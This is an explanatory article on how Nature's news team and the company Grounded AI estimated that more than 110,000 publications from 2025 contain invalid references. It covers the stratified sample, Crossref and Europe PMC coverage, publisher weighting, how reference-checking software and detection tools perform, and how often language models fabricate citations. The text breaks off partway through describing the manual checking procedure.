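# How Nature and Grounded AI estimated the number of 2025 papers with invalid references

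## What the estimate says and who made it

Since chatbots built on large language models came into wide use, some scholarly publications have cited works that nobody wrote. In April 2026, the news team of the journal *Nature* and Grounded AI, a British company that sells reference-checking software, published an estimate of how common this had become. In a sample of just over 4,000 publications from 2025, they confirmed 65 with at least one invalid reference, meaning a reference to a publication that does not seem to exist. About 7 million journal papers, book chapters and conference papers appeared that year. If the sample is representative, "more than 110,000" of them contain at least one invalid reference.

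The team first drew the sample from the 2025 output of five large publishers. *Large scale hallucinated citation problem in published literature* (Morley, 2026), a short online post by one of Grounded AI's founders, names them as Springer Nature, Elsevier, Wiley, Sage and Taylor & Francis. Grounded AI's software, Veracity, compared the references with databases and the web, and ranked the publications by how suspicious their reference lists looked. A manual check of suspect references then produced the 65. Finally, the team applied the share found in the sample to the year's 7 million publications.

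### Date and wording

Miryam Naddaf and Elizabeth Quill wrote the *Nature* feature containing the estimate. It appeared online on 1 April 2026 and in print on 2 April. Early reactions fit those dates. Morley posted about the feature on 3 April, and Longreads (2026), a site that recommends long articles, selected it on 6 April. On 7 May, the research-integrity news site Retraction Watch reported in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that *Nature*'s report had appeared the previous month.

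The feature does not contain the figure 111,000 or a May 2026 date, though the estimate sometimes circulates with one or the other. In May, *Nature* ran a news report on a different audit, a letter to *The Lancet* about 2.5 million biomedical papers. *Surge in fake citations uncovered by audit* (2026) reportedly restated the April result as about 1.6% of publications, which is the 65 as a share of the sample.

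Two looser versions of the number are also in use. "Tens of thousands" comes from *Nature*, and Retraction Watch repeats it, reporting that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 "might include invalid references generated by ...". Because 110,000 is more than tens of thousands, the vaguer phrase leaves some room for the estimate to be too high. "Hundreds of thousands" comes from Morley, whose post gives no calculation for it. The post also covers a wider set of defects, "fake/frankenstein citations", which includes references spliced together from parts of real publications. The wider definition may explain the larger number, but Morley may equally have overstated it out of a founder's enthusiasm. For publications that cite something nonexistent, the feature supports the figure of "more than 110,000".

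The words "might" and "generated by AI" matter because a thorough search can show that a cited work can't be found, but not who or what made it up. Retellings tend to leave out this uncertainty. The Slop's *Tens of thousands of scientific papers now cite sources that don't exist* repeats the figures of 65, 4,000 and 7 million, but states flatly that language models invented the references. People were inventing references long before language models existed. Ansorge (2026), in *From existence checking to semantic auditing*, traces some of them to paper mills, businesses that write fictitious papers for paying clients, and dates the trade to the 1960s. "Invalid" is therefore a safer word for what the team counted than "hallucinated", the usual word for a language model's inventions, which adds a claim about the cause.

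The estimate also counts publications, not references, so a paper with one invalid reference out of sixty counts the same as one whose references are mostly made up. Retraction Watch had earlier reported on a World Bank paper about obesity trends with at least 14 fake references, and on an article about bowel surgery in which a librarian found that 12 of the 14 references did not exist. Under *Nature*'s method, each would add one to the total.

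### References, DOIs and the databases that hold them

A reference normally lists the authors' names, a title, the journal or book, a year, and the volume and page numbers. Ansorge says it credits whoever had the idea or did the work, and lets a reader check the claim.

The importance of that check depends on where in a publication the reference appears. *Did you cite your sources?* (Cohen and Yagel, 2026) describes how references are used in each section of a medical paper. In the introduction, they establish what is already known and what gap the new study is meant to fill. In the methods section, they support the choice of questionnaires, definitions and statistical techniques. The results section often needs no references, except in a review of earlier studies, where the cited publications are the data and an invented one is bad data. In the discussion, references are used to compare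 the findings with those of other studies. An invalid reference attached to a passing remark could be removed without changing a paper's conclusions, but one that supplies the rationale for a method could not. *Nature*'s total includes both kinds of case.

Peer review can miss invalid references. Reviewers work unpaid, often with deadlines of ten days or two weeks, and the articles they review commonly cite fifty works or more. Ansorge, who reviews papers, acknowledges that most references go unchecked under those conditions.

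Many references now end with a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that should lead to one particular publication even if the publisher rearranges its website. Publishers register DOIs with Crossref, a shared registry, along with each publication's title, authors, journal, date and often its whole reference list. Crossref does not hold the text of the publications. Europe PMC, an archive of life-science literature, holds the full text of open-access articles, so software can read their reference lists as the journal printed them, along with the sentences that cite those references.

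People looking for invalid references can sometimes check a paper's reference list even when they can't read the paper. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article described a 2025 materials-science paper that was paywalled and not in the biomedical archives, but whose reference list was open at Crossref. The commenter counted at least nine invented references in it and listed nine DOIs that did not resolve. One of the references named J. Doe and J. Smith as its authors, and the others had similarly common pairs of names. The commenter also reported finding more than 300 other suspicious articles by searching for Doe and Smith together in a single reference, though an anonymous comment is weak evidence for that figure.

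A working DOI doesn't prove that a reference is genuine, as Morley shows with published examples in *The fake citation landscape*. One reference is to a 2020 paper on thyroid nodules in the journal *Cancer Cytopathology*. Its DOI works but leads to a different article, and the paper on thyroid nodules does not appear to exist. A 2022 trial of light therapy for sensitive teeth is real, but one article that cites it gives the wrong DOI, so a checker that relied on DOIs alone would accept the first reference and reject this one. Wrong DOIs can result from typing errors, software that misreads a page, or codes that have gone out of use.

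### How a language model produces a reference to nothing

A language model writes by choosing, piece by piece, a likely continuation of the text so far. Its training text includes enormous numbers of reference lists, and it learns their patterns closely, including which surnames go with which subjects, how titles in a field tend to be worded, which journals print that sort of work, and what a volume number looks like for a given year. When a user asks for a source, the model can follow those patterns to produce a complete entry. Unless the system around it also searches a database or the web, it doesn't check the entry against a record of real publications. An invented reference therefore has the same format and confident wording as one the model has reproduced correctly.

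Morley gives a neat specimen from a published article:

> Holder, T., et al.: Momentum-space topology in materials. Nat. Commun. 12, 2389 (2021)

The physicist Tobias Holder is real and has published in *Nature Communications* on related topics, but the journal has never published the cited paper. A specialist would probably not notice the error, because the author, subject and journal fit together. Longreads makes the same observation about the invented references in *Nature*'s feature, noting that the co-authors may really have worked together and the volume number may fit the date.

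Some researchers have learned of the problem by finding citations to work they never did. The Slop retells the case of the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, who found a plausible reference to a paper of his in a journal where he had never published. Ivan Oransky, who co-founded Retraction Watch, was listed as the author of a nonexistent work in a Springer Nature journal.

Early tests found that chatbots fabricated a large share of their references. Cohen and Yagel cite a 2023 experiment by William Walters and Esther Wilder, in which ChatGPT fabricated 55% of the works it cited when running GPT-3.5 and 18% when running GPT-4. Of the references to real works, 43% from GPT-3.5 and 24% from GPT-4 had substantive errors, such as a wrong author or date. In biomedicine, earlier studies put the fabricated share at 30 to 69%, according to the Lancet letter as quoted in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers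 rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a report from an infectious-disease research centre. These percentages describe unchecked chatbot output, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old models. They are a poor guide to published work, where the author may have used no AI, used a model that searches the web, or looked up each entry before submitting. Measuring how many fabricated references remain requires checking the publications themselves.

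Made-up references are easier to score than many other language model errors, because a cited work either exists or it doesn't, and nobody has to decide what the right answer was. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose references for their own, much larger audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, because they are a "uniquely verifiable object". Some cases are still difficult. Morley warns that when a title has been translated or a journal is hard to get hold of, a failed search may only mean that the searcher looked in the wrong place. This is why *Nature*'s definition uses the cautious phrase "does not seem to exist".

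### The parties and their interests

Grounded AI, which helped produce the estimate, sells Veracity, software that checks manuscripts for invalid references. The company named science and law as its first markets because facts and citations matter especially there, according to *Meet the startups*, a profile by Northern Data Group, a computing firm whose accelerator programme Grounded AI had joined. Its scientific customers are publishers and the firms that build software for them. Knowledgespeak, a publishing news service, counted eleven such organisations using Veracity to check manuscripts on arrival. Its report covered a new partnership with the Beilstein-Institut, whose scientific director welcomed the software as a way to spare editors manual cross-checking. SciFlow has built Veracity into its writing and publishing platform, and *eWorkflow partners with Grounded AI to integrate Veracity*,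 a notice from the publishers' trade association ALPSP, reports a similar deal with a manuscript submission system. Grounded AI also helped develop Alchemist Review, an AI assistant for journal editors, with the software firm Hum and IOP Publishing, according to ALPSP's *IOP Publishing explores expanded use of Alchemist Review for editorial workflows* (2025).

A large estimate is good publicity for a company in this position. Morley is open about the connection in the article on the Holder reference, telling publishers that failure to get ahead of bad references "may be a severe risk to longevity", calling the problem "entirely solvable", and noting that Veracity found every example in the article. The company also has a commercial reason to avoid false alarms, since an editor who keeps receiving them about genuine papers will soon stop reading them. Still, an estimate from a company that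 sells the solution needs some further check, which in this case is the manual one. Each of the 65 rests on a claim that a particular work can't be found, which anyone with a good library could in principle test.

*Nature* has a different potential conflict of interest. Its publisher, Springer Nature, is one of the five publishers in the sample, so the reporters were partly measuring their own employer's output. Springer Nature also published the bowel-surgery article with 12 nonexistent references. *Nature* states that its news team is editorially independent of the publisher. The publisher would presumably prefer a low estimate, while the journalists, like Grounded AI, would benefit more from a high one. There is no reason to think these preferences cancel out, but the published figures contain no evidence that either affected the result.

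The feature also includes comment on the result from Kathryn Weber-Boer of Digital Science, a company that sells research databases and analysis. Springer Nature's majority shareholder also runs Digital Science. That is no reason to dismiss the comment, but it comes from within the same corporate family as *Nature* and one of the publishers in the sample.

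## How the 4,000 publications were chosen

Grounded AI drew the sample, and *Nature*'s reporters later checked the suspect references. Naddaf and Quill (2026) report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that the company picked 2025 publications at random from Europe PMC and Crossref, taking an equal number per month from each of the five publishers. The sample covered all the subjects these publishers work in and included book chapters and conference papers as well as journal papers.

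Five publishers and twelve months make 60 cells, one for each publisher in each month. Just over 4,000 publications, spread evenly, come to about 68 per cell, or roughly 820 per publisher for the year. This is a stratified sample, in which researchers fix the number of publications from each cell and pick them at random. A single random draw from the combined output of all five publishers would have included many Elsevier papers and perhaps too few Sage papers to draw conclusions about Sage. Fixing the number per month also kept the sample from being concentrated in one part of the year, which would matter if authors used chatbots more in December than in January.

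The cells are too small to compare. The 65 confirmed publications average about one per cell, about five per month and 13 per publisher, so only a comparison between publishers has much chance of showing a difference, and even that comparison is weak.

### What Europe PMC and Crossref each supply

A random sample can only represent the list it is drawn from, called the sampling frame. Grounded AI used two sampling frames, which differ in coverage and contents.

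Veracity could extract the reference lists of Europe PMC articles from the full text. But the archive is biomedical and leaves out most engineering, law and history, as well as much paywalled work. *Fabricated citations*, the Lancet letter on biomedical papers, gives an idea of the archive's size. It found 2,471,758 papers from a little over three years in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an American archive that shares most of its full text with Europe PMC. That is about 790,000 a year, roughly a ninth of the 7 million publications in *Nature*'s total.

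The sample's spread across subjects must therefore have come mostly from Crossref, which registers publications in every field, paywalled or not. For these publications, the software had only the reference list the publisher had deposited. According to *A pipeline for matching bibliographic references with incomplete metadata* (2025), anyone has been able to read all deposited lists since 2022, but each publisher decides how to structure its entries. Some entries include the cited work's DOI. When a publisher leaves it out, Crossref runs scripts that try to infer it.

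A deposited list can also differ from the one in the article. *Detection of metadata manipulations* (2025) documents "sneaked references", which appear in the Crossref record but not in the article, and which raise the citation counts of whoever they name. One journal, now inactive, padded every deposited list to 155 entries with the same set of extra references. The study also compared reference counts for about 47 million articles. For 4.2 million of them (9%), the list extracted from the PDF was more than 5% shorter than the one at Crossref, though many of those gaps probably come from software misreading PDFs. Sneaked references are unlikely to have inflated *Nature*'s count, because a reference has to point to a real work to raise anyone's citation count.

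Entries missing from the database are a bigger worry. Kathryn Weber-Boer of Digital Science told Naddaf and Quill that large bibliometric databases might not index references that nobody can verify, so their records may not match the publishers' websites. If a publication's Crossref list lacked its unverifiable references, the software would have found no problem, and the count of 65 would be too low.

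The two frames also overlap, because nearly every open-access biomedical paper from these publishers has a Crossref record and could have entered the sample by either route. Unless Grounded AI corrected for this, life science makes up a larger share of the sample than of the publishers' output. That would lower the estimate if invalid references are more common in other fields, and Weber-Boer thinks computer science may be one such field.

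### How complete the Crossref reference lists are

Crossref's *Add references* encourages publishers to deposit references with everything they register, but publishers can add them later or not at all. When a publication has no deposited list and no full text in Europe PMC, the software has no references to check.

Crossref reports what percentage of each publisher's recent records include a reference list. Its *Participation Reports* defines "recent" as the current calendar year and the two before it. The journal-article figures below come from Crossref's *Find a member* for Wiley and from Crossref's equivalent page for Sage. The figures for all record types come from *Elsevier BV* and *Wiley*, two March 2026 pages from Research Nexus Score, an open-source tool that grades publishers using Crossref's statistics.

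| Publisher | Records counted | Number of recent records | Share with a reference list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | All types | 3,085,927 | 75% |
| Wiley | All types | 934,900 | 66% |
| Wiley | Journal articles | 655,337 | 82% |
| Sage | Journal articles | 193,309 | 88% |

These percentages overstate the gaps. The all-types figures include records such as whole journal issues, which have no reference list. The journal-article figures also include many items that wouldn't have one. Crossref's *I4OA Hall of Fame 2023 edition* explains that everything in a journal gets the type "journal article", including editorials and letters. Meeting abstracts printed in a journal supplement get the same label, and they can greatly outnumber the journal's real articles, as Daniel Evanko pointed out in a comment on Johnson (2026), *Fixing the Leaky Metadata Pipeline*, an interview with the creator of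 Research Nexus Score. The share of full research papers with a deposited list is therefore probably higher than 82% for Wiley and 88% for Sage.

For the other two publishers, the evidence covers whether they make reference lists public, but not what share of their records have a list. *Springer Nature becomes largest publisher to open up all reference lists* (2017) announced that the company would release the lists for all its academic books and the journals it owns, and would offer the same to the societies whose journals it publishes. The Initiative for Open Citations, a campaign for free access to reference data, names Taylor & Francis among the publishers that release theirs. *Crossref metadata statistics* (van Eck and Waltman, 2025) provides counts by publisher, publication type and year, but it uses a January 2025 copy of the registry, which predates almost everything in *Nature*'s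 sample.

The effect of these gaps depends on what Grounded AI did when it drew a publication with no reference list, which Naddaf and Quill don't say. If the company replaced it with one that had a list, the sample represents only publications with readable references, and its rate is too high for a total of 7 million that also includes items with no references at all. If the company kept the publication and counted it as clean, it missed any invalid references in a list that hadn't been deposited. As a made-up example, suppose 15% of a sample of 4,100 had reference lists that the software couldn't see. The 65 would then have come from 3,485 checkable publications, and the rate among those would be 1.87% instead of 1.59%.

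There is some reason to think that the missing reference lists don't hide an unusual number of bad references. Aadi Narayana Varma Dantuluri, who built Research Nexus Score, told Johnson that most gaps in Crossref records arise in the chain of companies between author and registry. He has seen authors' identity codes appear in a journal's records one month and disappear the next. When a publisher starts supplying a missing field, coverage usually improves across all its journals. If reference lists go missing in the same way, the gaps have little to do with whether a particular author relied on a chatbot. They could still leave out whole journals, and with them parts of a subject.

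### Equal numbers from unequal publishers

The five publishers differ greatly in size. Elsevier has 3.3 times as many recent records of all types as Wiley, and Wiley has 3.4 times as many journal articles as Sage, according to Crossref. Multiplying the two ratios makes Elsevier about eleven times the size of Sage, but this is only a rough estimate because the ratios count different types of record. The sample took equal numbers from each publisher, so a Sage publication was about eleven times as likely to be included as an Elsevier one.

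Dividing 65 by about 4,100 therefore gives the average of five publishers' rates, in which each publisher counts for a fifth. The rate for their combined output is a different quantity. To get it, one multiplies each publisher's rate by its share of the output and adds up the results:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + w₄r₄ + w₅r₅

Here w is a publisher's share of the five publishers' combined output, and r is the fraction of its sampled publications that have an invalid reference.

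An invented example shows how much weighting can change the estimated rate. One publisher has 40% of the output, four others have 15% each, and 820 publications are sampled from each of the five. If the big publisher has 9 of the 65 cases and the others have 14 each, the weighted rate is 0.40 × 9/820 + 4 × 0.15 × 14/820, or 1.46%. If the big publisher has 25 cases and the others have 10 each, the weighted rate is 1.95%. The unweighted rate is 1.59% both times, because the total is still 65 cases in 4,100 publications.

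The weights would make no difference if all five publishers had the same rate. Naddaf and Quill report "no clear trend across publishers", but they don't publish the breakdown. With about 13 cases expected from each publisher, chance alone would often produce counts as low as 9 or as high as 17, so a split of 9, 14, 14, 14 and 14 would look like no trend. A split of 25, 10, 10, 10 and 10 would be easy to notice, and counts that uneven would occur less than one time in a hundred if the true rates were equal. The reporters' remark is therefore compatible with the first version of the example and is evidence against the second.

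They also report that each publisher had more than five publications with references that the manual check couldn't validate. If that means each had at least six of the 65, the big publisher in the invented example could have had between 6 and 41 cases, giving a weighted rate between 1.37% and 2.44%. The true rate is very probably well below the upper limit, which would require a very large difference between publishers. Both limits are slightly uncertain, because "couldn't validate" may include some of the 13 publications that the manual check left undecided.

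Proper weighting would require deciding which subsidiaries count as part of each publisher. In 2023, Crossref noted that Hindawi, which belongs to Wiley, and F1000 Research, which belongs to Taylor & Francis, had their own membership numbers. Selecting publications by the parent company's number would have missed any still registered under the subsidiary's. Even a weighted rate would describe only these five publishers, whereas *Nature* applied its rate to the whole literature.

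### Details missing from the article

Naddaf and Quill give the sample size only as "more than 4,000" and "some 4,000". If every cell held the same number, the total would be a multiple of 60, such as 4,020, 4,080 or 4,140. The estimate slightly favours 4,020 or 4,080, since applying a rate of 65 in 4,140 to exactly 7 million gives slightly under 110,000. But the 7 million is rounded, and the choice hardly matters because the rate is between 1.57% and 1.62% for all three totals.

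The split between Europe PMC and Crossref could matter much more. If a tenth of the sample came from Europe PMC, those papers alone would give open-access biomedicine about its real share of the literature. If half did, it would have several times its share, and the estimate would largely describe biomedical papers. The split also determines how many reference lists the software read as printed and how many it took from the publisher's deposit.

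The article has no breakdown by field or type of publication either. Crossref's figures suggest that the mix of types varied greatly between publishers. Crossref's page for Wiley lists more than 655,000 recent journal articles, two conference papers and no book chapters, so a random draw of 820 would contain about three items that weren't journal articles. A random draw from Sage would contain about ten book chapters and no conference papers. Unless Grounded AI deliberately sought out chapters and conference papers, almost all of those in the sample came from Elsevier, Springer Nature and Taylor & Francis. It would then be hard, even with the full data, to separate a difference between journal and conference papers from a difference between publishers.

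## How the software checked references and ranked the publications

Grounded AI ran the sample of 4,000 publications through Veracity and ranked them by a risk score, and *Nature*'s team checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They narrowed the sample this way because two reporters could not have looked up every reference. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that the Lancet audit covered 125.6 million references in about 2.5 million papers, or roughly 50 per paper. At that rate, 4,000 publications would contain about 200,000 references.

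### Matching a reference to a record

According to Naddaf and Quill's outline of the procedure, Veracity searches scholarly databases and the web for an exact match to each reference or, failing that, the closest one. It then compares the reference with the record it has found. A mismatched title or DOI, missing authors or the wrong journal counts as a major issue, and lesser discrepancies count as minor. Veracity treats a reference as especially problematic if it can't find the work but the work should be easy to find, for example because scholarly databases index the journal named in the reference. A failed search for a recent article in a major journal is much stronger evidence of an invalid reference than a failed search for a report from a small regional society.

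Naddaf and Quill also print a reference that an AI model produced during a 2025 study. It credits J. L. Schleider, M. R. Abel and J. R. Weisz with an article called "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", in the 2022 volume of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. Naddaf and Quill don't say whether Veracity processed this reference, or in what order the software runs its steps, but a check would go roughly as follows.

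1. The software splits the entry into authors, year, title, journal, volume, pages and DOI.
2. It looks up the DOI, which begins like the DOIs of real articles in that journal but leads nowhere.
3. It searches for the title and finds no exact match. The closest results are probably real papers by the same people, because Schleider has published on single-session interventions for teenagers, the co-authors have published with Schleider, and some of their titles share words with the invented one.
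4. It compares the reference with the best candidate. Some authors agree, but the title and DOI don't, so the reference has major issues.
5. It considers whether a real article would have turned up. PubMed and Crossref both cover the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, so a genuine 2022 article should be in them, and the reference joins the especially problematic group.

A reference can have major issues even though the cited work exists. Morley gives the example of a 2017 paper in *Diabetes* about fat cells grown from stem cells. The reference has the right title, journal and pages, but wrongly lists Gofflot, Chartoire and Vasseur as the first three authors. Those three published together on a different subject and in a different journal. Another reference gives the wrong journal for a real paper about family conflict in hospices. Both would raise a publication's risk score, but neither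 is an invalid reference in *Nature*'s sense, because a reader can find the paper.

Grounded AI hasn't published the point at which a close match becomes a mismatch. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system and shows what such a choice involves. The software searches Crossref and two other scholarly databases, then the web if necessary. It accepts a candidate only if the two titles are similar enough, measured by how many single-character changes would turn one into the other. A language model then compares the reference with the candidate and gives a score from 0 to 10, and two cut-offs divide the scores into exact matches, minor errors and major errors. The researchers chose the cut-offs on one set of physics references and tested them on another, where the system put 88.9% of references in the right group. A second model reviews cases in which a working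 link leads to a paper with a different title.

According to SciFlow, Veracity also flags retracted works and citations that may not support the sentence they are attached to. These alerts matter to an editor, but they are unrelated to whether a work exists.

### The risk score and the 20,000 synthetic papers

Grounded AI gave each publication a risk score based on the number of references with major issues and how likely AI was to have caused those issues. To judge that likelihood, the company generated 20,000 synthetic papers and catalogued the errors in their references. Naddaf and Quill report that two AI models wrote the synthetic papers. Morley says the company used the ChatGPT API, which lets programmers send requests to OpenAI's models. Both accounts are true if the company used two OpenAI models, but none of the three writers names the models.

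The catalogue is useful because some errors are much more typical of language models than of people. A likelihood ratio expresses the difference:

likelihood ratio = share of AI-made errors that are of this type ÷ share of human errors that are of this type

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 30% of faulty references from language models name a nonexistent article in a well-indexed journal, but only 1% of faulty references from people do. The likelihood ratio is 30. Suppose also that a wrong year accounts for 10% of the models' faulty references and 20% of people's, a ratio of 0.5. If one faulty reference in ten comes from AI, the starting odds that AI produced a given one are 1 to 9. Finding that the article doesn't exist multiplies those odds by 30, to 30 to 9, or a 77% chance that AI was responsible. Finding a wrong year instead halves the starting odds, to a chance of about 5%.

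One simple way to score a publication would be to add up these chances. A publication with three missing articles would score 2.3, while one with ten wrong years would score about 0.5, less than one with a single missing article. Naddaf and Quill don't give the formula, and Grounded AI may combine the two factors differently. Some other developers disclose more. In *Hallucination Detector* (2026), a reference with a composite score of 80 or more counts as verified, one below 60 as likely hallucinated, and anything in between as a partial match.

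Besides the synthetic papers, the ratio requires a similar catalogue of human errors, ideally from papers written before chatbots existed. Morley told *Nature* that the problems in 2025 publications differ from those his team had found earlier, so the company has at least seen the older kind. The article contains no rates for either kind.

Multiplying a ratio for each wrong detail, as if each were separate evidence, would also exaggerate the result by counting one mistake several times. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* that when a model got the authors or the year wrong, it usually got the journal and the DOI wrong as well.

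Because a reporter had to confirm each case, a poor formula could not have added false cases to *Nature*'s total, but it could have kept real ones out of the top 100. Publications with a single bad reference were most at risk of being missed, since the score rises with the number of problems. The dental paper that cited a garbled version of Guillaume Cabanac's work is one such publication. Its co-author Brett Duane called the reference "a corrupted citation", which ChatGPT had suggested and the authors had added by accident. A fully synthetic paper, with a reference list written entirely by an AI model, does not represent a human-written paper with one careless addition well.

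### What errors language models make

Independent experiments give some idea of what Grounded AI's catalogue would have contained. For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (*JMIR Mental Health*, 2025), Linardon, Jarman and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for six literature reviews in June 2025. Depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder each had one general review and one on digital treatments. The researchers then searched for all 176 references in several databases and, if that failed, in the relevant issue of the journal.

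GPT-4o had made up 35 of the references (19.9%). Of the 141 real ones, 64 (45%) contained at least one error. DOIs were the least reliable detail, wrong in 38% of the real references that included one, while the author list was wrong in 15%. Of the 33 DOIs in the made-up references, 21 led to unrelated articles and 12 didn't work.

How often GPT-4o fabricated references depended heavily on the subject. It fabricated 6% of its references on depression, a heavily researched topic, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. The experiment was small, with only six reviews from one model, but people writing 2025 publications could have used GPT-4o.

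Topaz, Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026). Maxim Topaz also led the Lancet audit. The team took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply it without searching the web. The models fabricated 55.4% of more than 24,000 responses. The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their responses and got only 31.8% correct in every detail. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined to answer about half the time. It fabricated 21.3% of the answers it did give.

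Many of the errors followed a pattern that would be useful in a likelihood ratio. When a model cited a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was right 97% of the time and the year 96%, but the author list was right only 52% of the time. The wrong lists typically had the correct first author and invented co-authors. A person copying a reference might misspell a co-author's name or leave one out, but would be unlikely to replace everyone after the first author.

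Even so, the same model can make different errors in different tasks. Topaz and colleagues found a wrong author list in 70% of GPT-4o's references to real papers with a working identifier, compared with 15% of the real references in Linardon's experiment. The comparison is loose because the two teams scored references differently. One likely reason for the gap is that a model writing a review can choose papers that were often cited in its training data, whereas Topaz's models had to supply a reference for a particular point in someone else's argument. The share of references that exist also varies. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o suggested 274,000 references for 10,000 papers, and only 40 to 50% of the references existed. Grounded AI's error profile must therefore depend on what it asked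 the models to write, and the company hasn't published its prompts.

Models also fabricate references at different rates. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. If all 20,000 synthetic papers came from OpenAI's models, the risk score may be less sensitive to errors typical of other companies' models.

Rao and Callison-Burch gave three models with web search (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) the titles and first authors of 931 real papers and asked for complete references. Only 50.9% of the references were correct in every detail. Most of the faults were omissions, which affected 10.1% of the details checked, while the models invented 1.8%. The share of correct details was 92.7% for famous papers and 65.0% for recent ones. Because every paper in the test was real, the experiment can't show how often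 a model with search invents a paper.

The 2026 cardiology study *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* bears more directly on that question. None of the tools it tested invented a reference when asked for ten or fewer. When the researchers requested longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, 17% of its total, and all ten came after the eleventh entry in a list. An author who asks even a recent model for a long bibliography on a new topic still risks getting invented references.

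### Why genuine references set off alarms

Software can fail to find a real work because journals format references differently. For example, a program that expects the year after the authors may misread a style that puts it at the end. Naddaf and Quill report such formatting problems among references that Veracity flagged but the manual check found to be genuine. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay, a librarian, lists other difficulties, including author names with several spellings, inconsistent journal abbreviations and typing errors.

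A DOI would avoid most of these problems, but about 39% of the references available from Crossref (more than 698 million of 1.8 billion) lack one, according to *A pipeline for matching bibliographic references with incomplete metadata*. Software has to search for these references by title and author, and it can find a work only if a database contains it. Databases often lack books, theses, reports and articles in regional journals.

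In an older Crossref test, *reference matching for real this time*, the best method missed 5.4% of the records it should have found, mainly because of faulty database records and untidy reference text. If Veracity had missed the same share of 200,000 genuine references, it would have failed to match nearly 11,000 of them. That figure is only illustrative, since Veracity also searches the web and many references come with DOIs. But the risk of such misses explains why the software gives extra weight to works that should have been easy to find.

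Looser matching reduces false alarms but lets more invented references through, because the software may match them to real papers with similar titles. Searching the web can also make an invented reference look real. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT about a nonexistent paper that had 43 citations in Google Scholar, and it replied that the paper existed. Its evidence was a web page for another article that cited the same nonexistent paper. Google Scholar can create a record for a work that appears only in other publications' reference lists. Some of the 43 citations came from papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so a nonexistent work may have had years to accumulate citations.

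False alarms matter most when invented references are rare. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checking methods on computer-science references, some genuine and some deliberately corrupted or invented. The methods wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 70.2% of the genuine references. The method with the lowest rate checked only DOIs and caught just 22% of the bad references. Claude Opus 4.7, without database access, caught 90.6% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 15.4% of the genuine ones.

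In that collection, where more than half of the references were bad, about 87% of Claude's flags were right. Published reference lists have a much smaller share of bad references. Suppose, for illustration, that one published reference in 200 is bad. Out of 10,000 references, Claude would correctly flag 45 of the 50 bad ones and wrongly flag about 1,530 of the others, so only about one flag in 35 would be right. Giving a model access to databases doesn't necessarily help. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 search three databases, it caught more bad references but also raised more false alarms, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing.

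Ranking whole publications avoids part of this problem. If false alarms occur at random, most publications will have a few, and those with an unusual number of serious faults will rank highest. But formatting problems don't occur at random. If a program can't read a journal's reference style, it may fail on an entire reference list, which would make the publication look very suspicious. The second part of the risk score should help, as long as the faults don't resemble those in the synthetic papers.

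### The July 2026 comparison of detection tools

Badalova and Mayr, at the GESIS social-science institute in Cologne, tested five freely available tools in July 2026 on three scholarly documents with 104 references in total. They checked every reference by hand and judged 71 to be sound and 33 to be problematic. The problematic group was broader than *Nature*'s category of invalid references because it included real works with wrong authors, journals or DOIs.

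The counts below come from Badalova and Mayr. Precision is the share of a tool's flags that were correct, and recall is the share of the 33 problematic references that the tool flagged.

| Tool | Problematic references flagged | Sound references flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% | 97% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% | 94% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% | 88% |
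| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% | 73% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% | 55% |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference, but it flagged half of the sound ones. Hallucinator had the best precision, but nearly half of its flags were wrong. These figures come from documents in which almost a third of the references were bad. With the same error rates, precision would be far lower in ordinary publications, where bad references are rarer.

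The test is too small to show which tool is best, especially as 26 of the 33 problematic references came from one document. Some tools were also tested on documents they weren't designed for. HalRef expects papers in the page layout of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and HalluCiteChecker searches only local copies of three databases, which mostly cover computing and related fields. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors to trouble extracting references from PDFs, incomplete records and gaps in the databases. Much the same problems affected Veracity. They recommend that a person check every flagged reference.

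Badalova and Mayr didn't test Veracity, and *Nature*'s result can't substitute for such a test. The reporters confirmed invalid references in 65 of the 100 top-ranked publications, which is a success rate for publications at the top of a ranking, whereas Badalova and Mayr counted individual references. Nobody has published Veracity's recall, so there is no way to calculate how many affected publications it ranked below the top 100.

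Publishers who use such software don't rely on it alone either. IOP Publishing screens submissions with Alchemist Review, which Grounded AI helped to develop, but its head of research integrity writes that the checks "still rely on human verification" (Eggleton, 2026, *Citation manipulation is on the rise. Here’s how we’re tackling it*). A false alarm takes up some of an editor's time and may lead to an awkward letter to an author. In *Nature*'s analysis, the reporters checked a fixed number of publications, so each one that reached the top 100 because of a formatting problem might have displaced one with an invalid reference.

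## How invalid references were told apart from ordinary mistakes

*Nature*'s reporters checked the 100 highest-ranked publications by hand, using a procedure that Naddaf and Quill print as a flowchart. For each suspect reference, it has up to three steps:

1. Follow the link or DOI. If it leads to the cited publication, the reference is genuine.
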